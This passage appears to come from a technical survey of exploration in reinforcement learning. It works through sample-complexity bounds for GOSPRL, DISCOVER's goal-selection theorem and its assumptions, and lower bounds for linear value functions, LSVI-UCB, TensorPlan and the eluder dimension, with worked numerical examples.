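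This is compatible with the extra factor of S in ordinary mazes. A linear bandit is a linear MDP with a single step, and in the worst case it takes on the order of d²/ε² rounds. An ordinary maze needs a separate feature for each action in each state, so d = SA and d² = S²A², which is larger than S²A. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the two-phase approach to kernels, which allow infinitely many features.

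### Shortest paths between any two states

A robot can't work in episodes if nobody carries it back to the entrance. In *A Provably Efficient Sample Collection Strategy for Reinforcement Learning*, Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020) study how such a robot can prepare for any destination. After exploring, it must be able to get from any state to any other at close to the lowest cost, for any cost function with a cost per step between c_min and 1. They call this goal-free cost-free exploration. If every step costs 1, this means finding near-shortest routes between all pairs of rooms. Every state must be reachable from every other, and D is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs for the longest of these journeys.

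Their algorithm, GOSPRL, first calculates how many tries of each action a learner with a simulator would need. It then treats every state that still lacks tries as a goal, follows an optimistic shortest path to the set of goals, tries a missing action there, and starts again. Collecting n tries in this way takes Õ(nD + D^1.5·S²A) steps. For positive costs and ε of at most 1, the whole exploration phase takes

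Õ(D⁴ΓSA/(c_min·ε²) + D³S²A/(c_min·ε) + D³ΓSA/c_min²)

steps, where Γ is the largest number of states to which one action can lead.

For a maze with D = 50 and Γ = 3, with ε = 1 and a cost of 1 per step, the three terms are 75 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 billion steps. Lowering the minimum step cost to 0.01 raises the total from 577 billion to about 73 trillion. If some steps are free, the guarantee is relative only to policies whose average travel time is at most a chosen multiple of the shortest.

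The maze has about a million pairs of start and destination, but their number doesn't multiply the bound, because one sufficiently accurate model works for all of them. In the leading term, Γ replaces the second S in the bounds for arbitrary rewards, so preparing for every destination multiplies that term by 3 rather than 1,000. The middle term still contains S², and at ε = 1 it is the largest of the three.

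## DISCOVER: a bound that depends on the distance to the goal

A robot that has to reach one particular room doesn't need to know the rest of the building. But if the room is far away, sending the robot straight for it in every episode doesn't work. The robot receives −1 for every step until it arrives. As long as it never arrives, every episode has the same total, so the totals don't show which direction is better. DISCOVER, the method of Diaz-Bone and colleagues, has the robot practise on nearer goals that seem to lie on the way.

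### How the agent chooses a practice goal

The agent has one goal-conditioned policy and a record of every place it has been, which at first contains only the entrance. At the start of each episode, it picks a place from this record and tries to reach it. If it arrives early, it moves at random until the episode ends, which can take it to new places. It then trains on its recorded steps, mostly treating a place it reached later in the episode as if that had been the goal, so it also learns from failed attempts.

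The agent picks the goal g with the highest value of

α·[V(s₀, g) + β·σ(s₀, g)] + (1 − α)·[V(g, g⋆) + β·σ(g, g⋆)].

Here s₀ is the entrance and g⋆ is the target. V(a, b) is minus the estimated number of steps from a to b, and σ(a, b) is the uncertainty of that estimate. In the version with neural networks, V is the average of several networks' estimates and σ is their standard deviation. The number β sets the width of the margin, and α is a weight between 0 and 1.

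Diaz-Bone and colleagues call V(s₀, g) the achievability of a goal, because it is high for places the agent reaches quickly. They call σ(s₀, g) the goal's novelty, because the estimates disagree about places the agent doesn't yet reach reliably. The second bracket is the goal's relevance, an optimistic estimate of how close the goal is to the target.

Suppose the robot has been in three rooms and β = 1. The numbers after the ± signs are the uncertainties.

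| Room | Steps from entrance | Steps to target | Score with α = 0.1 | Score with α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloakroom | 2 ± 0.1 | 20 ± 1 | −17.3 | −3.6 |
| Gallery | 10 ± 2 | 24 ± 2 | −20.6 | −9.4 |
| Landing | 9 ± 2 | 13 ± 3 | −9.7 | −7.3 |

With a small α, the robot practises reaching the landing, while with a large α it keeps going to the cloakroom, which it already knows. A rule based only on novelty would not distinguish between the gallery and the landing, although the gallery is in the wrong direction.

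This is a UCB rule in which the options are practice goals. The unknown average reward of a goal is

r⋆(g) = α·V⋆(s₀, g) + (1 − α)·V⋆(g, g⋆),

where V⋆ is minus the true shortest distance. As in a linear bandit, one observation also gives information about other options. The list of options grows as the agent learns to reach more places.

The weight α has to be below one half. Let d⋆(a, b) be the shortest distance from a to b, and let D = d⋆(s₀, g⋆). A route through g is never shorter than the shortest route, so d⋆(s₀, g) + d⋆(g, g⋆) ≥ D, and therefore

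r⋆(g) ≤ −αD − (1 − 2α)·d⋆(g, g⋆).

The target's true score is r⋆ = −αD. If α is below one half, this is the highest true score, and any other goal scores lower by at least 1 − 2α for every step that separates it from the target. At exactly one half, every goal on a shortest route ties with the target. Above one half, the entrance scores higher than the target, and a perfectly informed agent would stay at the entrance.

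The theorem keeps α fixed, but in practice Diaz-Bone and colleagues adjust it during training so that the agent reaches about half of the goals it picks. They describe raising α when the agent reaches too few goals, which makes the next ones easier. Their printed formula has the opposite sign and would make the next goals harder.

### Five assumptions

The theorem is about a simplified agent. Take an empty hall of 11 by 11 tiles, with the robot in one corner and the target in the opposite corner, 10 tiles to the right and 10 tiles ahead. The robot moves one tile per step and its moves never fail, so D = 20. Diaz-Bone and colleagues assume the following:

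1. **Linear distances.** For every goal the agent can currently reach, V⋆(s₀, g) = φ(g)·θ and V⋆(g, g⋆) = ψ(g)·θ′. The agent knows the d-dimensional feature vectors φ(g) and ψ(g), which are orthogonal to each other. It doesn't know the weights θ and θ′, whose lengths are at most 1. In the hall, the tile (x, y) is x + y steps from the entrance and 20 − x − y steps from the target. The features x and y are enough for one distance and 1, x and y for the other, so d = 5.
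2. **Noisy feedback.** After choosing the goal g_t, the agent observes y_t = r⋆(g_t) + noise. The noise meets the condition in the theorem of Chowdhury and Gopalan, with R as its size.
3. **Regression.** The estimates V and the uncertainties σ come from ridge regression, as in linear UCB, with φ(g) as the features for one distance and ψ(g) for the other.
4. **Goals along the way.** For every goal g′ and every distance ℓ between 0 and d⋆(g′, g⋆), there is a goal g with d⋆(g′, g) = ℓ and d⋆(g′, g⋆) = ℓ + d⋆(g, g⋆).
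5. **Expansion.** Let 𝒢_t be the set of achievable goals, those the agent reaches in episode t with probability at least α. It contains the entrance from the start. Once the agent has selected a goal, all goals within (1 − α)κ steps of it are achievable from the next episode on. The number κ > 0 is the expansion rate.

With κ = 2 and α = 0.1, selecting a goal makes everything within 1.8 steps of it achievable. Here α is the weight in the score and the minimum probability of success, and it is also part of the expansion distance.

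### The proof

The proof divides learning into stages. If the best goal the agent can achieve at the start of a stage has a true score of r⋆, then by the end of the stage it can reach a goal with a true score of r⋆ + Δ, where Δ is a fixed amount.

The regret in each episode of the stage is the difference between the best score at the beginning of the stage and the score of the goal the agent chose. With d linear features, Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound limits the total regret over m episodes to about d√m, ignoring logarithms, so the average regret is at most about d/√m.

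Applying that bound requires a small change to Assumption 3, under which each distance is estimated by regressing the mixed number y on that distance's own features. The two sets of features often vary together, so part of one distance ends up in the estimate of the other. In the hall, for example, every step away from the entrance is a step towards the target. A single regression of y on all the features avoids this and makes the problem an ordinary linear bandit.

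Low regret only means that the agent chooses goals about as good as the best one it had at the start of the stage. To make progress it needs a better one, and assumption 4 supplies it. Suppose the agent practises on a goal g′ that is at least ℓ steps from the target. Some goal g lies ℓ steps further along a shortest route. Moving from g′ to g reduces the remaining distance by exactly ℓ and increases the distance from the entrance by at most ℓ, so

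r⋆(g) − r⋆(g′) ≥ (1 − α)ℓ − αℓ = (1 − 2α)ℓ.

Let ℓ = (1 − α)κ, so that g becomes achievable by assumption 5, and call the gain x = (1 − 2α)(1 − α)κ. If the average regret has fallen to x − Δ, at least one chosen goal g′ is within x − Δ of the best score from the start of the stage. The goal ℓ steps beyond it then has a score of at least

best − (x − Δ) + x = best + Δ.

The average regret d/√m falls to x − Δ after m = d²/(x − Δ)² episodes. The proof counts only episodes in which the agent reached its chosen goal. Each attempt succeeds with probability at least α, so a stage takes about m/α episodes.

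Repeating this raises the best achievable score by Δ per stage. The score is −(1 − α)D at the entrance and −αD at the target, so the agent has to gain (1 − 2α)D, which takes (1 − 2α)D/Δ stages. No goal other than the target has a score as high as −αD, so the target must be achievable by then. If the agent gets within ℓ steps of the target before then, assumption 5 makes the target achievable directly.

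Multiplying the number of stages by the length of a stage gives

N ≈ (1 − 2α)D/Δ × d²/(α(x − Δ)²).

A small Δ means many stages, while a Δ close to x requires very accurate estimates in each stage. The product Δ(x − Δ)² is largest at Δ = x/3, where it equals 4x³/27. The agent thus keeps a third of the gain from each step along the route and can lose the other two thirds to regret. Substituting x gives

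N ≈ (27/4) × Dd²/(α(1 − 2α)²(1 − α)³κ³),

which Diaz-Bone and colleagues state, without the constant, as

N ≤ Õ(Dd²/(α(1 − 2α)²(1 − α)³κ³)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the target is achievable after at most this many episodes. One factor of κ comes from the number of stages, and two come from the accuracy each stage requires. An agent that expands twice as fast therefore needs an eighth of the episodes.

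### The best weight and the hall

The bound is smallest when α(1 − 2α)²(1 − α)³ is largest. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

1/α = 4/(1 − 2α) + 3/(1 − α), or 12α² − 10α + 1 = 0.

The solution below one half is α = (5 − √13)/12, or about 0.116. The product is then 0.0473, and dividing 27/4 by it gives

N ≈ 143·Dd²/κ³.

The bound changes little when α is near its optimum. Diaz-Bone and colleagues recommend about 0.1, which raises the bound by only 1%, but α = 0.3 nearly triples it and α = 0.4 makes it almost 14 times as large.

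For the hall, with D = 20, d = 5 and κ = 2, the bound is about 8,900 episodes. This comes from 34 stages of 263 episodes each, with about 31 successes per stage. If the robot knew the way, it would need only 12 practice goals, each 1.77 steps beyond the last.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues contrast their bound with the work of covering the whole goal space. A ball of radius 20 in m dimensions contains on the order of (20/2)^m = 10^m cells with sides of length 2. An m-dimensional version of the empty hall could represent the positions of a robot arm with m joints that moves one joint by one notch per step. The distances are still linear, with m features for one and m + 1 for the other, so d = 2m + 1.

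| Dimensions | Cells to cover | Features d | Bound with D = 20, κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 5 | 8,900 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 9 | 29,000 |
| 6 | 1 million | 13 | 60,000 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 21 | 157,000 |

Going by the theorem, practising in every cell would be easier than using DISCOVER in two dimensions but much harder in six or ten. Each added dimension multiplies the number of cells by 10, while d² grows only quadratically. The number of cells is a rough measure of the size of the search, not a lower bound on episodes, since an agent can learn about several cells in one episode.

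The last column omits the constants and logarithms in the regret bound. With Chowdhury and Gopalan's constants, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, a stage in the two-dimensional hall needs about 33,000 successful attempts instead of 31, and the total is about ten million episodes.

### Two problems with the formula itself

The number of episodes should not depend on the unit of distance. But if we measure the same hall in half-steps, D and κ both double and Dd²/κ³ falls to a quarter of its value. The formula is missing a factor, the square of the scale of the values and the noise, because the assumptions treat this scale as a constant.

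In the hall, the scale grows with the distance to the target. Chowdhury and Gopalan assume that feature vectors have length at most 1. If the weights also have length at most 1, no distance can exceed 1, but the target is 20 steps away. Chowdhury and Gopalan note that longer features or weights increase their regret bound. With weights long enough for the hall and noise of one step, the ten million episodes become more than 100 million. If the noise also grows in proportion to the distance, as it may when longer journeys vary more, the bound grows like D³d²/κ³. It is linear in D only if the scale of values and noise stays fixed as the target moves further away.

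The scale also affects the margin. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a rule for small mazes that adds an estimated value to an uncertainty, both between 0 and 1. With a multiplier of 1 on the uncertainty, the paper has no guarantee about how uncertain the chosen goal is. The guarantee needs a multiplier of 2/ε, and then the uncertainty decides nearly every choice. DISCOVER's theorem uses a formula for β based on R, d and δ, which gives about 12 in the hall, while the version with neural networks uses β = 1.

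The other problem makes the bound larger than necessary. Every stage of the proof starts its regression again and discards the earlier observations, although assumption 1 has the same weights θ and θ′ throughout. An agent that kept its data would make only about d²/(x − Δ)² successful attempts with regret above x − Δ in the whole run, instead of in every stage. Every other successful attempt raises the best achievable score by at least Δ, and this can happen at most (1 − 2α)D/Δ times. The same assumptions therefore support a bound of order

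(d²/κ² + D/κ)/α.

In the hall, this gives about 560 episodes, compared with 8,900 from the published formula, with the same constants left out of both. The improvement also shows how much the linear assumption contributes, because once the robot has learned five weights near the entrance, it can find its way across the entire hall, including parts it has never seen.

### Few features or one per goal

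Distances are linear in the coordinates because the hall is empty. If a wall with a single gap at one end crossed the hall, a tile just behind the wall could be 3 steps from the target in a straight line but 20 steps away through the gap. Distances would then no longer be linear in the coordinates, so the agent would need additional features that describe the wall, and it would have to know them before it explores.

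Giving every goal its own feature always works, because any list of distances is linear in such features. But d is then at least the number of goals, so the bound grows at least with the square of that number. For the 121 tiles of the hall, 143·Dd²/κ³ comes to 5.2 million, and for an arm with a million positions to about 4 × 10¹⁴. The theorem therefore replaces the volume of the goal space with the distance to the goal only if a few known features already describe the distances. Linear bandits rely on the same condition to handle a million options.

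### Who tells the agent how far it still has to go?

Under assumption 2, the feedback on a goal g includes the distance from g to the target. With α = 0.116, that distance makes up 88% of the weight. But the robot has never been to the target, and it receives a reward of −1 per step on the way to g wherever the target is. The rewards from a walk to the landing, for example, can be used to calculate how long the walk took but not how far the landing is from the target.

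Diaz-Bone and colleagues acknowledge this and call it a generalization condition. If the agent cannot learn how g relates to the target by traveling to g, it may never reach the target. The feedback in assumption 2 is a noisy version of the distance sign that reduces the search through a row of closed doors to two openings. Because the theorem assumes this feedback, it doesn't contradict the lower bound for trees, where taking a branch gives no information about which leaf is better.

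Such information can also be an explicit input. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) give UCBVI a rough value Ṽ(s) for each state. The optimal value V⋆(s) must be at most c·Ṽ(s) for some factor c ≥ 1. Their algorithm caps the values it plans with at c·Ṽ(s) and makes its bonuses proportional to Ṽ instead of the horizon H. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle and the goal is on the right, a good Ṽ makes the caps in the left half so low that the agent can ignore that half.

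This algorithm has the same regret as UCBVI run only on the states that the hint cannot rule out, apart from a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes. A useless hint therefore leaves the agent with all the states. Gupta and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, even the best general exploration strategy has to visit every state at least once in the worst case. Their bound shows how much exploration a hint of a given quality avoids. In DISCOVER's theorem, the quality of the feedback enters only through the noise level R, which the soft-O notation hides. When the noise is large, the number of episodes grows with R².

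### How practice turns into new abilities

Assumption 4 excludes some buildings in which moves have random results, such as the one where the robot can reach the library only through a side room it cannot choose. In that building, no goal is one step from the entrance hall and one step from the library, so the agent has no intermediate goal to practise on.

The expansion assumption replaces the hardest part of the problem. In its formal version, the agent only has to select a goal for everything near it to become achievable. Under this version, the robot could select 12 tiles along the route in 12 consecutive episodes and fail to reach any of them, and the target would still become achievable. The informal version in the paper's main text requires the agent to have achieved the nearby goal. The proof also covers this more sensible version, as long as the agent updates its estimates only after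 successes, because the proof takes its good goal only from the successful episodes.

A single success at g makes every goal within 1.77 steps of g achievable from the next episode on. The agent never has to learn which action takes it from g to the next tile, or how often that action fails. The factor SA in UCBVI's bound comes from having to learn this. The DISCOVER bound contains neither S nor A because it assumes the result of that learning, at a fixed rate κ. The bound grows with 1/κ³, so it is larger when κ is small because movement is hard to learn, as for a four-legged robot.

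Diaz-Bone and colleagues relax the feedback assumption so that the agent only has to reach the chosen goal with probability at least α within K episodes, instead of within one. The bound then grows by a factor of K, which could depend on the number of states and actions.

Under Yang and colleagues' rule for small mazes, the agent can select only goals to which it has already observed a path. At the start, the only such goal is the entrance, where the agent already is, so it selects the entrance and never takes a step. A few random moves at the start don't guarantee that it leaves. If one of two actions leads to the next room and the other leaves the agent where it is, the agent may try only the second and then stay at the entrance forever. Yang and colleagues conclude that a complete proof needs a mechanism for expanding the frontier, with its own guarantee that the agent discovers every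 nearby goal. DISCOVER takes that guarantee as its fifth assumption.

The theorem also assumes that the agent chooses from the set 𝒢_t of achievable goals, but this set depends on true distances and success probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. Under the actual rule, the agent chooses among places it has already visited. It may have reached some of these only once, by luck, so they may not be achievable, and it may never have visited some goals that are.

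The recommended weight of 0.116 also follows from how the assumptions use α. Let a be the weight on achievability, p the minimum probability of success and ρ the expansion distance. The same proof then gives

N ≈ (27/4) × Dd²/(p(1 − 2a)²ρ³).

For fixed p and ρ, this is smallest at a = 0, so the agent would do best to ignore achievability and choose goals only by their closeness to the target. A positive weight is better only because, under assumption 5, the chance of success rises with the weight. That assumption is plausible, since an agent reaches easier goals more often, but the theorem doesn't explain why achievability belongs in the score.

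### Do earlier bounds depend on the volume of the goal space?

Diaz-Bone and colleagues say their bound does not depend on the volume of the space of all tasks. They cite AdaGoal and write that earlier bounds do depend on that volume and soon become useless as the number of dimensions grows. This is true of AdaGoal's bound for ordinary mazes, which grows with the number of states. If each cell of a six-dimensional goal space is a state, there are a million states.

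For linear mixture MDPs, however, Tarbouriech and colleagues proved in the same paper that Õ(L⁴d²/ε²) steps are enough for AdaGoal. The number of goals appears in this bound only inside a logarithm.

AdaGoal can also search for a single target at an unknown distance, if the user starts with L = 2 and doubles it until the target is on the list of reachable goals. For a target 20 steps away, the last run has L = 32. With d = 5 and ε = 1, that run takes about 26 million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Like DISCOVER's bound, which came three years later, this bound depends on the distance to the target and the number of features.

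The two bounds are hard to compare directly. AdaGoal's bound counts steps and grows with the fourth power of the distance D, while DISCOVER's counts episodes and is linear in D if the scale is fixed. An episode that reaches the target has at least D steps, which accounts for one of the extra factors of D in AdaGoal's bound. The features in AdaGoal's setting also describe how the robot's actions move it, and the agent learns the unknown weights from its own moves, while the features in DISCOVER's setting describe distances to places, and the agent receives noisy reports of those distances.

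The guarantees differ even more. When AdaGoal stops, it returns a policy for every goal within L steps that reaches the goal in close to the fewest possible steps, but it requires a reset action and a finite set of states.

Under DISCOVER's theorem, the agent reaches the target within N episodes with probability at least α. With α = 0.116, a single attempt will probably fail, and the agent needs 25 independent attempts for a 95% chance of reaching the target at least once. The theorem doesn't give a stopping rule or bound the number of steps the agent takes to reach the target. Yang and colleagues write that a full sample-complexity result needs, among other things, a stopping rule, a specified policy for each goal and a bound on how far that policy is from the best. An owner who only wants the robot to find a room may not need these, because the robot can detect when it has arrived, but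 getting it to go there reliably every morning requires further training that the theorem doesn't cover.

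## Linear value functions: when few features are not enough

DISCOVER's theorem assumes that distances are linear in a few features that the agent knows. In a linear bandit, this kind of assumption helps a lot, because ten unknown weights can determine the rewards of a million options. In tasks with many steps, it is not always enough. Since 2019, researchers have proved that even if an agent knows d features in which the optimal values are linear, the number of episodes it needs can grow exponentially with d or the horizon H.

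### A million leaves and 11,000 features

The proofs use the fact that d-dimensional space can hold about exp(γ²d/8) vectors of length 1 that are nearly perpendicular to one another, with dot products between −γ and γ. At most d vectors can be exactly perpendicular. With γ = 0.1, about 11,100 dimensions are enough for a million nearly perpendicular vectors, and twice as many are enough for a trillion.

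*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) uses such vectors as the features of the states in a tree. Suppose a robot turns left or right 20 times to reach one of 2²⁰ (about a million) leaves. One leaf has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. If the weights θ equal the features of the winning leaf, the predicted value φ·θ is 1 at that leaf and between −0.1 and 0.1 at the others, so it is never wrong by more than 0.1. The same method works at every level of the tree, because only one state per level lies on the way to the reward.

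Suppose the robot visits a leaf and finds no reward. The features of any other leaf, used as weights, still predict a value within 0.1 of 0 at the visited leaf, so the robot rules out only the leaf it visited. As with the closed doors, it has to visit about 524,000 leaves on average to find the reward. In a linear bandit, finding no reward would rule out many possible weights.

Du and colleagues prove that finding a policy within 1/2 of the best, with probability 0.9, can take on the order of

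min(S, 2^H, exp(dδ²/16))

episodes, where δ is the largest error of the linear prediction. This holds even if the robot knows the layout of the tree and the values of all policies are linear up to δ. Nearly any choice of random features makes the tree hard in this way.

The bound matters only when the error δ is well above 1/√d. With ten features and δ = 0.1, exp(dδ²/16) is about 1, so the theorem doesn't rule out fast learning. Lattimore and Szepesvári later proved that if the values of all policies are linear up to δ, an agent with a simulator can efficiently find a policy with a shortfall on the order of √d·δ. In the tree, √d·δ is about 10 and the largest possible reward is 1, so the two results are compatible.

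### Exactly linear values

The tree is no longer hard when the linear fit has no error. Wen and Van Roy showed in 2013 that if the optimal values are exactly linear in d features, and neither moves nor rewards are random, an agent needs to act suboptimally in at most d episodes, however many it plays. Each of those episodes reduces the dimension of the set of weights that could still be right.

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that random rewards in the last step are enough to destroy this guarantee. Their task has exponentially many actions, each with its own nearly perpendicular vector, and one secret action is the best in every state:

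- The secret action gives a reward and ends the useful part of the episode.
- Any other action gives nothing and leads one level deeper into a tree.
- At the last level, the other actions give a reward of 1 with a tiny probability.

The optimal value of a wrong action is exactly linear in the features, so an agent could work out the weights from a few such values. But to measure one, it would have to act optimally afterwards, which means taking the secret action next. An agent that doesn't know the secret action can learn only from the rewards at the last level. In this construction, the values shrink by a factor of about 4.5 at every level if γ = 0.1. After 20 levels they are more than 10 trillion times smaller, and distinguishing them from zero takes a correspondingly large number of tries. Weisz and colleagues conclude that the agent needs at least min(e^Ω(d), Ω(2^H)) tries, where Ω hides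 constants, even with a simulator.

Learning can remain hard even without the tiny values at the last level. If the best action in every state beats all others by a fixed gap, an agent with a simulator can learn efficiently, but Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021) proved in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* that an agent without one can't.

In their task, each room has an action that leads to it. Taking that action from another room succeeds with a probability between 1/6 and 1/2, and otherwise the episode is effectively over. One secret action ends the episode with a reward, and it is the best action in every room. Until the last step, the other rewards don't depend on which action is secret. With 50 steps, the robot's chance of getting that far in an episode is at most about 1 in 560 trillion, so in practice it has to find the secret action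 by trial and error. About 4,000 features are enough to build such a task with a million actions.

A simulator can put the robot directly into the last step, where each action's reward equals its optimal value. The task is then a linear bandit, and about d well-chosen tries are enough to find the weights.

These results show how fast the difficulty can grow, but they don't show that tasks with few features are hard. The number of actions in this construction is about exp(d/288), so with fewer than 200 features there is only one action and nothing to learn.

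### Linear transitions and LSVI-UCB

The difficulty disappears if the transition probabilities are also linear. In a linear MDP,

p(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a)μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a)μ_d(s′),

and the rewards are linear in the same features φ. The agent knows φ but not the functions μ₁, …, μ_d. These can contain infinitely many unknown numbers, whereas a linear mixture MDP has only d unknown weights.

For any function V of the next state, its average after taking action a in state s is

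φ₁(s, a)c₁ + … + φ_d(s, a)c_d, where cᵢ is the sum of μᵢ(s′)V(s′) over all s′.

This is linear in the features even if V is a poor estimate of the optimal values. The agent can therefore use regression to plan backwards from its own estimates, without observing any optimal values.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, turned this into an algorithm called LSVI-UCB, for least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds. Before each episode, it does the following for h = H, H − 1, …, 1:

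1. For every earlier episode, it adds the reward at step h to the highest estimated value at the state that followed.
2. It fits these sums with a linear function w·φ, using ridge regression.
3. It sets Qₕ(s, a) to w·φ(s, a) plus β times the width of φ(s, a), as in linear UCB, but never above H.

It then takes the action with the highest Qₕ at each step. The multiplier β is of order dH, with an extra factor of √d compared with a linear bandit, because the estimates in the first step come from the same data as the regression, and the proof has to cover every value function the algorithm might produce.

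The regret over N episodes is Õ(√(d³H⁴N)), so d³H⁴/ε² episodes are enough. With d = 10, H = 50 and ε = 5, that is 250 million episodes, regardless of the number of states or actions. Jin and colleagues give the number as d³H³/ε², which is a factor of H lower than their regret bound supports. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Hu, 2022) presents a version with the best possible regret up to logarithms. The first proof of this result contained an error, which was fixed by using a value function that changes only rarely.

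LSVI-UCB tolerates small deviations from linearity. If the transition probabilities are within ζ of linear ones in total variation distance, it loses up to about ζdH² more per episode. Keeping this extra loss below 5 in the example requires ζ to be at most 0.0002.

Most mazes are not linear MDPs with few features. If moves never fail, each action leads to exactly one state, and the formula needs at least one feature for every state that a move can lead to. The empty hall with 121 tiles therefore needs 121 features, although five are enough to describe its distances. The tree needs at least a million, which is why LSVI-UCB's guarantee doesn't contradict the lower bounds.

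Jin and colleagues asked whether a weaker assumption would be enough. They found that, under mild conditions, the backward calculation turns linear functions into linear functions for every policy only if the transitions are linear. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the corresponding property for general function classes Bellman completeness and notes that guarantees for value-based algorithms typically require it.

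### Few actions, or linear values for every policy

Another way around the lower bounds is to limit the number of actions. Weisz, Amortila and colleagues (2021), in *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability*, study an agent that has a simulator and knows only that the optimal value of each state is linear in d features. Their algorithm, TensorPlan, keeps a set of possible weights and picks the weights that predict the highest value at the start. It then simulates episodes and checks that, in each state it reaches, the predicted value equals the expected sum of the reward and the next state's predicted value for at least one action.

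If the weights pass all the tests, those actions earn about the predicted value, which is at least the optimal value because the choice was optimistic. If the weights fail, TensorPlan adds the state to its list of constraints and picks new weights. At least one of the A actions fits exactly when the product of the A prediction errors is zero. That product is not linear in the weights, but it is linear in about d^A products of weights, so at most on the order of d^A tests can fail when there is no noise. With d = 10 features, this bound is about 10,000 failures for 4 actions and 10²⁰ for 20 actions.

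An agent that can query an expert avoids this exponent. In *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (2022), the number of rounds is of order d ln(B/ε), where B is an upper bound on the length of the weight vector.

Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, showed that exponential lower bounds apply once the number of actions reaches about the smaller of d^(1/4) and √H, where d is the number of features and H the number of steps. For 10,000 features and 100 steps, that is ten actions. They also found that an agent that knows all the features in advance can plan efficiently with any number of actions if state values and action values are both linear at every state, but not if they are linear only at the states it can reach. Features that also fit the unreachable states contain information about which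 states are reachable, and that information is hard to get in robotics.

A stronger assumption is that every policy has linear values, not just the best one. Weisz (2023), in *Online RL in Linearly q^π-Realizable MDPs*, proved that under this assumption an agent without a simulator needs only polynomially many episodes. Such a task becomes a linear MDP if the agent skips the states where the choice of action hardly matters. The algorithm learns which states to skip, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

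Recent work has mostly addressed the computation. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for tasks in which moves never fail. If only the policies in a given class have linear values, learning a near-optimal policy is NP-hard, according to *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025). For linear MDPs, *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends the guarantees to objectives such as visiting all parts of a building evenly. The number of episodes still grows like 1/ε², but the bound has a factor of at least d⁸.

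### The eluder dimension

When rewards or values are not linear, researchers need a substitute for d. Russo and Van Roy proposed the eluder dimension in 2013. Given a class of possible reward functions and a tolerance ε, a new option is independent of the earlier ones if two functions in the class can differ by more than ε on it even though their squared differences on the earlier options add up to at most ε². The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every option is independent of those before it, which is the number of times an agent can be surprised.

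The eluder dimension is K for K unrelated options and of order d ln(B/ε) for linear functions. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), UCB has regret of order √(T × eluder dimension × ln of the number of functions). *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) still uses a variant that adds up squared uncertainties.

The eluder dimension can be exponential in d even for a class as simple as single neurons that output max(0, θ·x − 1/2). If θ is one of exponentially many nearly perpendicular unit vectors, the neuron outputs 0 on all the others, so trying those reveals nothing about its output at θ. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* points out that the eluder dimension can be too pessimistic and that a different algorithm does better on this class.

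In tasks with many steps, the eluder dimension of the value functions can also make learning look easier than it is. It is small for linear functions, but the exponential lower bounds still apply to them. The eluder dimension measures how quickly an agent learns from observed values, and the agents in those tasks can't observe the optimal values.

### Why DISCOVER's bound is not exponential

DISCOVER avoids these lower bounds through its second assumption, under which the agent receives noisy readings of the optimal values themselves.

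Linear distances are not enough without these readings, even when the target is close. Weisz, Amortila and colleagues also built navigation tasks with about d actions, no random moves and a target on the order of d steps away. The optimal values in these tasks are linear, but even an agent with a simulator needs on the order of 2^min(d, A/2)/d tries.

A lock with 30 switches shows why having few features is not always enough. One unknown setting opens it, and a robot flips one switch per step, with a reward of −1 each step until the lock opens. The shortest distance from any setting to the open one is the number of switches in the wrong position. This is exactly linear in the 30 switch positions and a constant, 31 features in all. The lock also satisfies DISCOVER's assumptions about goals along the way and expansion, since the robot can reach any setting it chooses. But the reward is the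 same at every closed setting, so the robot has to try about 537 million settings on average.

Wen and Van Roy's guarantee doesn't apply here because it requires linear values in episodes of fixed length. The values aren't linear with one step left, because every closed setting then has the same value, however many switches are wrong.

If the robot could see the number of wrong switches after each try, 31 settings would be enough. It would try one setting, then flip each switch in turn and see whether the number went up or down. If the readings were noisy, it would only need to repeat some of them.

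The neural-network version of DISCOVER receives no such readings. But the agent knows which place is the target, so it may learn to estimate distances from its trips between other places and apply this to the target. Diaz-Bone and colleagues also note that the networks learn partly from their own earlier estimates, which can introduce a bias that shifts during training. In the theorem, the linear assumption keeps this bias under control.

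## DISCOVER in experiments and in later tests

Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested DISCOVER on three kinds of simulated task, each with a simple and a hard version, to find out whether the networks learn the right direction. In these tasks, a four-legged robot called the ant walks through a maze to a given spot, a robot arm moves a cube to a given place, and a point moves through a random maze that can have more than two dimensions.

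They trained every agent with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous movements, and repeated each run with ten random seeds. Episodes lasted 100 to 250 steps. They compared DISCOVER with four other ways of choosing the goal for an episode:

- HER always aims for the target itself.
- Uniform selection picks a random place that the agent has reached before.
- MEGA picks the place the agent has visited least, among those it can currently reach.
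- DISCOVER without its relevance term considers only how achievable and how novel a place is.

DISCOVER learned to reach the target faster than all four, and its lead was largest on the hard versions. In the arm task, HER beat some of the rules that choose easier goals. The cube can go almost anywhere in that task, so a rule that doesn't favor goals in the direction of the target spends many episodes on irrelevant places. Diaz-Bone and colleagues also ran methods that never choose intermediate goals, including one that rewards curiosity. None reached the target, even on the simple versions.

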